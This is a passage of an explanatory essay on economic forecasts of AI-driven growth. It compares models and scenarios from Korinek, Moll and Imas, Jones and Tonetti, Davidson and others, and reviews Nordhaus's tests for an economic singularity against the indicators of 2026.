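Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting the growth of each product's output by its share of spending. Suppose automated products account for half of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while the output of everything else grows by 2 percent. GDP then grows by 16 percent. But automated products get cheaper, and people may spend the savings on other things. If the automated share of spending falls to 20 percent, GDP growth falls to 7.6 percent, and at a 10 percent share it falls to 4.8 percent, even though automated output still grows by 30 percent a year.

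Moll and Imas list several kinds of spending that could grow in this way. Some jobs are too messy to hand over to a machine. Some services, which they call relational goods, are worth more to the buyer because a person provides them. Other products need scarce physical inputs, such as land in a particular city. This is the weak-links argument applied to what consumers buy, and it needs only one such category to be large. Measurement can strengthen the effect because statisticians value most government services at cost. A public school that taught twice as well on the same budget would therefore add nothing to GDP. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI.

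The most developed reply is *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who developed the task-based model with Acemoglu. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. If AI can do all valuable work, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck as computing power expands. People could keep some supplementary work, such as live theatre, for themselves forever without slowing the supply of energy, medicine or machines, so output would still grow in step with computing power.

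Restrepo's result concerns the long run and assumes AI that can perform every task, so it doesn't rule out messy jobs and scarce inputs remaining bottlenecks until 2040. Relational goods are a weaker obstacle, because they would hold down measured growth only if people chose to spend most of a rapidly growing income on each other's services. People who made that choice would be unlikely to feel that the economy had failed to grow.

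### Buyers for the output, and investors to produce it

Growth also depends on someone buying what the machines make. The writer Martin Ford has argued that an economy built on mass markets must decline once automation goes far enough, because wage earners are also the ones who buy the products. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post in Imas's newsletter, discusses this argument.

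However, income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines. Total income equals the value of total output, so demand collapses only if the owners neither spend nor invest their income. Rich people do save more, but when returns on capital are high, they have a strong incentive to invest those savings in more machines. Imas himself seems to regard a collapse in demand as one of the less serious obstacles, and part of his conversation with Philip Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast covers why it is unlikely. A temporary shortfall is easier to imagine. If millions of people lost their wages within a year or two, spending could drop before investment made up the difference, and governments might respond late.

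Investment is the harder part of the assumption to meet. At today's ratio of capital to output, growth of 15 percent a year from capital alone would require people to invest about 60 percent of output. Households in Korinek and Suh's model invest nearly that much because capital earns such high returns. Real firms would have to expect those returns before seeing them, and build factories before there were customers for the output.

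### No destructive cyberattacks

AI that can write software can also break into it. Gans mentions AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Moll and Imas assume that the economy would grow fast only if such incidents don't destroy much of its value.

Direct damage from attacks would have to be enormous to keep growth in single digits. If attacks destroyed 10 percent of output every year, output would be lower but would grow just as fast. To keep growth below 10 percent in an economy that would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year, the share destroyed would have to rise every year, reaching more than a third of output after a decade. One very large attack could push growth below 10 percent for a year, but it could not keep it there for fifteen years.

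Attacks could do more harm to growth by making people cautious. Acemoglu argues for confining AI systems to safe domains, which would deliberately slow adoption. Gans objects that this would stop much of the experimentation that shows what AI is good for. He expects society to learn to manage AI's faults after they appear, as it has learned to manage people's. If Acemoglu's approach were adopted after a serious attack, Gans's assumption would fail, and so would the assumption of fast automation.

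### Automated research

The last assumption is that AI will do research and make technology improve explosively. The main doubt is that a shortage of computing power may limit AI companies more than a shortage of researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 on computing power. If the exponent on researchers were the remaining 0.3, a hundred times as many of them would speed up the work only fourfold. This is one person's guess, but the exponent is close to the two-thirds weight that Cunningham and colleagues take from research spending.

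The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model would supply more chips, but it is slow, which matters a great deal for a forecast that ends in 2041.

Explosive growth also probably does not need automated research. Trammell and Korinek treat AI that produces goods and AI that produces knowledge as separate sources of faster growth, and think that sufficiently advanced AI would probably supply both. An AK economy can grow explosively without automated research, so the claim that "all five must hold" is too strong in general, though it is more reasonable for the next fifteen years. The AK route needs robots that are cheap compared with what they produce, and at the prices Erdil and Besiroglu cite they are still too expensive, so a lot of research has to happen first.

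## Which assumptions separate the forecasts

The models behind these forecasts differ in so many ways that their results alone don't show which differences matter. Korinek and Charles Jones have taken different positions in the dispute, but they and their colleagues make the comparison easier by running one set of equations with different inputs. Their results for 2030 range from barely noticeable to explosive.

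The paper comes from Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic promise, and some of the model's starting values come from the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Acemoglu, Moll, Restrepo and Tonetti commented on an early draft, though *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model, says the company did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic has no single view on the question. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, accepts that AI could cause something like a singularity by automating innovation, but not as soon or on the scale that Dario Amodei has forecast.

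### Five inputs and three scenarios

The model divides American workers into two groups. AI directly affects the work of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, who make up 62 percent of employment. It affects everyone else, including electricians, cooks and drivers, only indirectly.

Reviewing contracts is a convenient example of the five inputs. AI may be able to help with this task (reach), and firms may use it for 40 of every 100 reviews (adoption). It makes each of those reviews cheaper (gain per task). In some of them, AI does the whole job, while in others it assists a lawyer (automation share). New work for people may also appear, such as auditing the AI's reviews (new tasks). The increase in TFP is approximately

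0.6 × reach × adoption × gain per task,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is a natural logarithm, so that 0.45 means 57 percent higher productivity. In the middle scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

All the scenarios start from the same estimates of reach and adoption for mid-2026. Reach was 14 percent, based on the tasks for which people used Claude at work. Adoption was about 10 percent, lower than the 18 percent of firms that used AI in late 2025, because those firms used it for few tasks and not every time. Multiplying reach by adoption gives the share of the country's work that AI did, about 1.4 percent. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

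| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Input: adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (reach × adoption) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Input: productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Input: share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Input: new tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Result: GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
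| Result: GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Result: labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Result: unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Reach is 2.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, adoption is three times as large, and the logarithmic gain is 2.7 times as large. Together, these differences multiply to make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. Nearly all the divergence comes after 2027.

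In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income is 45 percent instead of 60 but the economy is one third larger. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher because workers there have become relatively scarce.

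### Which inputs matter most

If displaced workers could change occupations immediately, the logarithmic rise in GDP, including the effect of extra investment, would be approximately

reach × adoption × (g + (1 − n)·q − ½·q·g) − ⅓·r,

where g is the gain per task, q is the share of AI's work that it does alone, n is the number of new tasks per automated task, and r is the rise in the cost of renting capital. The term (1 − n)·q represents work that moves to machines, which frees people for other tasks. The next term is negative because tasks are complements, so spending shifts away from automated tasks as they get cheaper. The substantial scenario gives 0.12 × 0.84 − 0.015, or 0.086, which is a gain of about 9 percent. Unemployment reduces it to the published 8.3.

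Reach and adoption multiply the whole expression in brackets, while a larger gain per task raises only part of it. The following results show the effect of raising one input at a time from its substantial to its extreme value in the exact version of this formula.

| Input raised to its extreme value | GDP above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Reach, from 30% to 50% | 16% |
| Adoption, from 40% to 60% | 14% |
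| Gain per task, from 57% to 123% | 11% |
| New tasks, from 25 to 0 per 100 automated | 11% |
| Automation share, from 75% to 90% | 10% |
| All five | 43% |

GDP depends more on how much work AI does than on how much better it does that work. Changing the inputs together also raises GDP by much more than the sum of the increases from changing each one alone. The published extreme result is 32 percent rather than 43 percent because many displaced workers are unemployed or remain in occupations that no longer need them.

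The results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this, but point out that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price, the extreme scenario would raise GDP by 21 percent, and average wages would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital were available in any amount at today's price, GDP would rise by 43 percent and wages by 30 percent.

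### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40 percent of the tasks it could do. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on suitable tasks, and 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

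The researchers put each respondent's answers into the model instead of asking for growth forecasts. The median result is 5.3 percent growth, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results fall between 3 and 10 percent. According to Anthropic, about one in ten respondents holds views consistent with the extreme scenario.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median member of the public, when asked directly, forecast growth of only 2.5 percent. The two surveys had different samples and questions, but people may also not connect their expectations for AI with their expectations for the economy. Converting survey answers into model inputs may also exaggerate how much work AI will be able to do. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied a median expectation that AI would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but when they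 were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using the lower figure would cut the implied GDP gain by more than half.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for explosive growth is robots. Because AI affects only cognitive work in the model, physical work still limits output. If AI could be used for all cognitive work and firms always used it, output under the extreme scenario's other settings would be a little more than twice what it would be without AI. Even with an unlimited gain on each task, it would be less than six times as large. The 15 percent growth in 2030 therefore reflects a rapid move to a higher level of output and would not last. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model robots.

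They also leave out continuing improvements in the machines that were already doing their tasks before 2024, which could raise both growth and the labour share. Other omissions could make the results too optimistic. The model has no recessions or financial crises, and layoffs in it don't lead to further layoffs when the workers affected spend less. It also ignores policy. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development as possible political obstacles. On the other hand, the model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres.

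Anthropic reports that reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Why research adds less than one percent

Faster innovation contributes little, even in the extreme scenario. AI raises research effort only by making the economy larger, since research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI. A research budget that is 32 percent larger can raise the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to at most 2.2 percent. In the scenario, growth reaches only 2.0 percent, partly because the budget grows gradually and partly because ideas get harder to find. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If research effort stayed as far above the no-AI path as it is in 2030, the stock would be about 10 percent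 larger after several decades.

Korinek is also an author of the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth explodes because better software supplies more AI researchers. In the scenarios paper, new ideas help people work better but don't improve AI or extend its reach. The models also differ in how quickly research gets harder. The scenarios paper uses a β of about 2.9 for all ideas, while Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. Growth in the scenarios model could not explode even with those lower values, because the model lacks the feedback loop between software and AI researchers.

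The contribution of less than one percent doesn't show that automated research matters little. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound and say that the assumed gain per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself. According to Anthropic's guide, the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. Self-improvement may therefore make the extreme inputs possible, even though the model doesn't calculate it.

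### Where each position stands

| Position | Tasks automated, and when | Physical work | σ | Research feedback | Investment | Horizon and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of GDP within ten years | Not modelled separately | Not needed for the TFP estimate | None | Rises with productivity | Ten years; less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Moll and Imas | No figure; adoption lags behind ability | Messy jobs and scarce inputs remain | No value given | Limited by computing power | May come too slowly | 10 to 15 years; growth of 4 to 5% |
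| Korinek and colleagues | 4, 12 or 30% of work by 2030 | No robots | 0.5 between tasks | Only through a larger research budget | Capital grows 3% per 1% rise in its rental price | 2030; growth of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, or the computer industry's pace | Many tasks stay human for decades | 0.3 between tasks | Yes, with β at 3 | Not a main constraint | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income around 2060 |
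| Korinek and Suh | All, after 5 or 20 years | Included | 0.5 between tasks | Not needed | Households save 56% of output | Decades; growth of 18% |
| Trammell and Korinek | Essentially all; no date | Included; machines build machines | Above 1 between capital and labour | Adds to growth but not needed | High returns encourage saving | Long run; dramatically faster growth |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all, possibly this century | Requires cheap robots | Perfect substitutes under full automation | Not needed | Saving of 20 to 40% if an AI worker costs $15,000 | This century; 30% growth about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work |
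| Farboodi and colleagues | All eventually, but slowly | Not modelled separately | Below 1 between tasks | None; data improve machines | People save and build capital | Infinite output at an unspecified date |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% elsewhere, from the start | 5% | 1 between tasks, or lower if automation spreads fast enough | Central | Output buys chips, without construction delays | Infinite output within six years |

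A low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) does not by itself rule out explosive growth. Korinek and Suh get explosive growth with the same σ as the scenarios paper, because machines in their model eventually do every task. Whether any essential tasks stay human, and for how long, matters more. Physical work is the most likely to stay human.

### Differences of fact and differences of question

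Several of these disagreements are about things researchers can measure. The extreme scenario requires adoption to rise from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, and surveys of firms will show whether it does. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should reveal how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Researchers can also measure the cost of robots, the difficulty of improving software, and how quickly investors supply capital when returns rise.

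Some forecasts for the same years conflict. Growth of 15 percent in 2030 would prove Moll and Imas wrong. Acemoglu expects AI to affect work worth 4.6 percent of GDP by 2034, compared with about 7 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario. Forecasters who agreed about what AI can do could still disagree about how quickly firms will use it.

Other forecasts seem contradictory only because they answer different questions. Acemoglu estimates what AI will save on existing work within a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen after AI could do most or all work, so they could both be right. Coey cites a result from an early draft by Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, whereas the substantial scenario reaches a gain of 8 percent by 2030. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, but the lower figure extends past trends, while the higher one follows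 from assumed inputs.

Davidson and colleagues' model produces infinite output in six years, while Jones and Tonetti's produces infinite income around 2060. One reason for the gap is that Davidson and colleagues assume from the start that AI does all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti let automation spread gradually. They differ on this partly because they are studying different questions. The two teams also make different assumptions about how easily tasks substitute for one another and how quickly research gets harder, and evidence can help settle both.

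## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If growth were already heading toward a singularity, ordinary economic statistics should show some sign of it. William Nordhaus of Yale, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, devised tests for such signs and applied them to American data. He circulated a first draft in 2015 and published the final version as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). A revised draft with the same title, Nordhaus (2017), sets out the models and tests with data that end between 2012 and 2015. He concluded in all three versions that the singularity is not near.

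### Two routes to faster growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but the overall economy grew at its usual pace. Computing can raise total growth a lot only if it becomes a much larger part of the economy. This could happen if consumers spend more of their income on information goods as these get cheaper, or if firms replace workers and other inputs with information capital, such as computers and software. Both require an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1.

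On the demand side, suppose productivity grows at a rate h₁ in a fast-improving industry and h₂ in a slow one. Prices fall accordingly, and

growth of (spending on fast good / spending on slow good) = (σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂).

Nordhaus gives computers as an example. They accounted for about 2 percent of spending in 2000, and their price was falling by about 10 percent a year relative to other goods. With σ at 1.25, the ratio of computer spending to other spending rises by 2.5 percent a year, so after a decade computers account for 2.6 percent of spending, which is close to what happened. Consumption then grows only 0.06 percentage points a year faster. At that pace, computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending. Even if they accounted for nearly all spending, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year, no faster than computers improve, so the demand route can speed up growth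 but can't produce a singularity.

The supply route can. Nordhaus assumes that labour and capital produce a single good, that people save a constant share of output, and that all technological progress improves capital. Growth is then

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is capital's share of income and h is the rate at which capital improves. If σ is below 1, better machines become so plentiful that α falls towards zero, and output ends up growing only as fast as the labour force. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and the economy turns into an AK economy whose A increases every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

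Nordhaus simulates an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Ordinary starting values give a similar path. The following figures assume that capital initially earns a third of income and is worth three years' output, that people save 20 percent of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

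| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth rate of output | Growth rate of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 40 | 63% | 13% | 10% |
| 50 | 73% | 18% | 15% |
| 60 | 83% | 28% | 22% |
| 70 | 91% | 47% | 37% |

The early decades are slow because σ is only a little above 1. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, so effective capital per worker must grow about 33,000-fold to raise capital's share from one third to 80 percent.

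Wages accelerate too. In this model they always grow four fifths (1/σ) as fast as output, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. By year 80 of Nordhaus's own run, they are growing by 200 percent a year. This result depends on treating all workers as one group that machines replace imperfectly. Nordhaus also considers a version in which machines substitute perfectly for unskilled workers, whose wages then fall as fast as the price of machines. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for adding up columns of figures until mechanical calculators made them redundant.

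*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) faults Nordhaus for not distinguishing growth that becomes infinite at a particular date from growth that rises without limit but stays finite. Nordhaus's model produces the second kind, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion, because capital improves at a constant rate. The distinction matters little for his tests, since he dates the singularity to when growth passes 20 percent a year.

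### One demand test and six supply tests

The 2015 draft had one test for the demand route and six for the supply route, and five of the seven failed. The 2017 revision replaced two of the failed supply tests, on capital prices and wages, with tests of σ and of mismeasured productivity. The published article kept the revised list.

| Test | Expected if a singularity is approaching | American data | Verdict |
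|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
| Elasticity of substitution | σ between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates of 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | TFP growth rises | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
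| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital | Rises as a share of all capital | Rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Mismeasurement | TFP speeds up outside information technology | No general speed-up | Negative |
| Capital prices (2015 only) | Fall rapidly relative to wages | Fell slowly outside computing | Negative |
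| Wages (2015 only) | Grow ever faster | 1.1% a year in 2000–2013, down from 2.0% in the 1990s | Negative |

To test the demand side, Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for up to 90 categories of consumption since 1929. Across all periods, categories whose prices fell relative to the rest lost a little of their share of spending, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. This shift slowed total consumption growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Between 1990 and 2013 the relationship reversed, with an implied elasticity of about 1.2, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. Among the information sectors, internet services and information equipment gained share as they got cheaper, while photographic equipment lost it.

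**Elasticity of substitution (σ).** Capital per worker and capital's share have both risen since the 1960s, either because machines replace workers easily or, possibly, because technology has changed in capital's favour for other reasons. Nordhaus estimates σ at 1.19 for 1965–2014 if he rules out a steady change of that kind, and at 0.83 if he allows for one. He admits that on the most important parameter "the data speak softly if at all", and other researchers' estimates also fall on both sides of 1.

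He also estimates an elasticity for information capital, which is 1.57 for information-processing equipment from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 since 2000. These estimates compare information equipment with other capital, so they show whether firms bought computers instead of other machines and provide little evidence about whether computers can replace people.

**Productivity.** TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and was much slower after 1970. Nordhaus calls faster productivity growth a central prediction of the theory, but not a distinctive one, because many other things could cause it.

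**Capital's share** was about 40 percent in 2015, and in Nordhaus's simulation growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the share reaches 80 percent. If the share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach that level in 85 years, in 2100. Nordhaus adds a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the period he uses to fit the trend. The true uncertainty is larger, because the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate it would take 200 years to reach 80 percent.

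**Capital relative to output.** Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow ever faster than output if a singularity were approaching. Computer capital grew faster than output, by 21 percentage points a year in the 1990s and 6 points after 2000. But computers made up so little of the capital stock that total private capital still fell relative to output.

**Information capital.** Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. If this share kept growing by 1.5 percent a year, as it did over those 52 years, it would reach 80 percent around 2150. All of the gain from 1990 to 2012 came from intellectual property, which rose from 4.6 to 6.4 percent, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent.

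**Mismeasurement.** Some economists in Silicon Valley argue that official statistics miss rapid productivity growth. Nordhaus tested this indirectly by looking for faster TFP growth in industries that use information technology. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, for example, they also underestimate the growth of its inputs and so overstate its TFP growth. He found no general acceleration between 1987 and 2014. TFP in computers and electronics grew by 7.6 percent a year, but growth there was slowing.

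This check can't detect errors in measuring productivity growth for products that consumers buy directly, such as phones, which Nordhaus calculates separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5 percent of GDP, so if statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate it for the whole economy by 0.25 points. The 2017 draft gives 0.025 because of an arithmetic error. An extra quarter of a point is noticeable when TFP growth is 1 percent, but it is far too small to hide explosive growth.

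The published article calls its conclusion "tentative" and emphasises that the tests can give early warning. Some of the tests may rely on older data. In the files of Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the productivity spreadsheets date from 2019, but those on capital stock and consumption date from June 2014.

### The indicators in 2026

A team at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell now updates several of the tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American indicators and compares each with the range expected from its behaviour up to 2019. A value in the top 5 percent of that range counts as strong evidence of an economic transformation, and one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026 two indicators were strong, four were mild, six were neutral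 and none was contradictory. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Indicator | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Electricity generation | Mild |
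| Growth of output, TFP and output per hour (three indicators) | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain (two indicators) | Neutral |
| Energy consumption | Neutral |

Six of the twelve indicators rate as mild evidence or stronger, whereas only a fifth would be expected to if nothing had changed. But the indicators overlap, and the lab centres the range expected if nothing had changed on each indicator's trend value in 2010, so an indicator that simply continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence. The lab describes both of the strong indicators as continuing old trends. They correspond to the two tests that gave positive results in Nordhaus's data, and they are still positive for much the same reason.

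People disagree most about the result of the **productivity** test. In February 2026, Ma reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that firms were entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. The Stanford tracker, updated in July, shows no break from recent levels. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the recent gains came mainly from falling hours of work, whereas output led from the first year of the 1990s boom. CSIS therefore thinks 2009 is a better comparison than the 1990s.

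Falling hours are consistent with automation, because replacing workers would reduce hours. But output isn't growing unusually fast, so the fall could just as well reflect weak hiring. AI may also still do too little work to show up in the data. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025. If it made those hours 20 percent more productive, output per hour across the economy would be only about 1 percent higher. This test could turn positive within a few years if firms use AI much more, but several years of 3 percent productivity growth wouldn't show whether an explosion or another boom like that of the 1990s was coming.

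**Capital's share** has kept rising, but AI can explain little of the rise so far. The modelling study *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have lowered the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Capital's share was already rising by more than that every year before modern AI existed.

The data centre boom should appear in **information capital**. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice the 2025 figure, or roughly $760 billion. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so if its private capital is worth three times that, the 2026 investment would be a little over 0.8 percent of the stock. Even if all the money bought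 information capital in the United States and none of it wore out, information capital's share of the total would rise by about 0.8 points a year. That is eight times the average pace between 1960 and 2012, but the share would still take more than 80 years to rise from 10 percent to 80 percent.

In practice the effect is smaller, because some of the money pays for buildings, and chips lose their value within a few years. Information equipment's share of business equipment has only recently returned to its early-2000s level. So the boom strengthens a test result that was already positive, but would bring Nordhaus's date much closer only if investment kept multiplying.

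**Capital prices** may be the test whose verdict has changed most, although Nordhaus no longer uses it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose following the price of AI services, adjusted for quality, together with the share of income that AI capital earns. The two are connected by

growth of (AI capital's income / labour's income) = (σ − 1) × fall in the price of AI relative to wages,

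where σ is the elasticity between AI capital and labour and both changes are in logarithms. If the price of AI halves each year relative to wages, a σ of 1.25 raises the income ratio by 19 percent a year, while a σ of 0.8 lowers it by 13 percent. A collapse in AI prices is therefore a warning sign only if AI's share of income rises at the same time.

Official figures measure both poorly. A company that buys its own server records an investment, but one that rents the same computing power in the cloud usually records a running cost, so information capital appears to belong to the software industry rather than to the firms that use it. Price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI models. And because a few firms make most of the investment in AI, a change in the national capital share may reflect their profits more than any replacement of workers elsewhere. Bontadini and colleagues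 made a first attempt at a better price index, which suggests that AI will be used extensively in the years to come. Their other estimates are more conservative and suggest that many firms have yet to reorganise around the technology.

**Wages** are still not accelerating. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, finds a widening gap between productivity and pay, and slower wage growth between 2019 and 2023 in occupations exposed to AI, though it can't establish that AI was the cause. Weak wages would count against a singularity only in a model like Nordhaus's. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse while output explodes, so weak wages could occur with or without a singularity, and Nordhaus was right to drop the test.

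The **mismeasurement** test remains unresolved. The Stanford lab leaves it out because there is no regular data, but plans to add it with the help of GDP-B, a project that tries to measure benefits missing from the national accounts.

### The problem with the capital-output test

The lab also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, because it isn't clear which way the ratio should move. It might rise at first, as companies buy computers that don't yet raise output much, and fall later, as each unit of capital produces more.

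In the example simulation, the result depends on how capital is measured. Valued at cost, capital falls from three years' output at the start to less than half a year's output by year 70, because each dollar of machines produces far more. Adjusted for quality, as in Nordhaus's test, the ratio of capital to output rises, but its growth slows from about 8 percent a year at first to 4 percent in year 70, even while economic growth explodes. With several kinds of capital, the ratio could accelerate for a time as fast-improving information capital became a larger part of the total. Still, the negative result on this test is weak evidence against a singularity.

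### Hanson's challenge

Robin Hanson discussed the first draft in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He accepted the findings that four of the six supply predictions have the wrong sign and that the best estimates of σ are below 1. He praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fits the data better.

The model fits the data badly from the start. When capital earns 40 percent of income and improves by 10 percent a year, the improvement alone adds 4 percentage points to growth. Capital earns about 40 percent of income in the American economy too, but total growth is only 2 to 3 percent a year. Capital as a whole therefore can't be improving nearly that fast, even though computers are. This also weakens the forecast of 2100, because the 80 percent threshold comes from a simulated economy that doesn't resemble the real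 one.

Hanson's 2001 model arguably meets his own challenge. In the model, growth and the income shares stay constant until computers are cheap enough to replace people, and then growth jumps. An economist applying Nordhaus's tests before the jump would find no acceleration in productivity and no rise in capital's share, and would conclude that the singularity was not near. The model's growth rate before the jump, 4.3 percent a year, is too high for the United States, but different parameter values could lower it without removing the jump.

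### Whether the tests would give warning

A contributor to an online forum thread, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, makes the same point more strongly, writing that self-improvement that begins only after AI crosses a threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data". This is too strong if automation is gradual, because AI that took over one occupation after another would change prices, working hours and investment well before it could do everything. But the objection holds for models with a sharp threshold, and Nordhaus's tests can't show whether the real economy has one.

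Nordhaus himself gives a reason to expect one. He notes that going from two pilots to one doubles the productivity of an aircraft's crew, while going from one to none raises it without limit. He also argues that superintelligent machines could take over the work of automating tasks, and would then automate faster than people could invent new tasks for themselves. His tests concern the replacement of labour in production, and don't measure how much of the work of automation machines already do. He deliberately sets aside models in which faster research drives the acceleration. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, software could therefore improve explosively for some time before productivity or capital's share moved.

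Nordhaus's results also depend on the period he studies, and most of his data begin in 1929 or later. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses world output over the past 10,000 years, during which growth accelerated greatly. Davidson explains the earlier acceleration by a feedback in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. That feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Nordhaus's data therefore come almost entirely from a period without the feedback that AI might restore. Still, acceleration tends to persist from one period to the next, so the slow growth since 1970 makes a singularity in the next few years somewhat less likely.

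The most common complaint is that Nordhaus extrapolates in a straight line from a process that should accelerate. This matters less for capital's share than the complaint suggests, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. In the example simulation, where technology improves at a constant rate, capital's share is rising by about 0.65 points a year when it stands at 40 percent. At that pace it would take 62 years to reach 80 percent. It actually takes 46, so the straight-line estimate is moderately wrong.

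The larger risk is that AI speeds up the improvement itself. If the yearly rise in capital's share started at 0.47 points and doubled every 20 years, the share would reach 80 percent in about 40 years, instead of the 85 it would take at a constant rise. If the yearly rise doubled every ten years, it would take 28 years. Data from before 2015 could not have ruled out either case.

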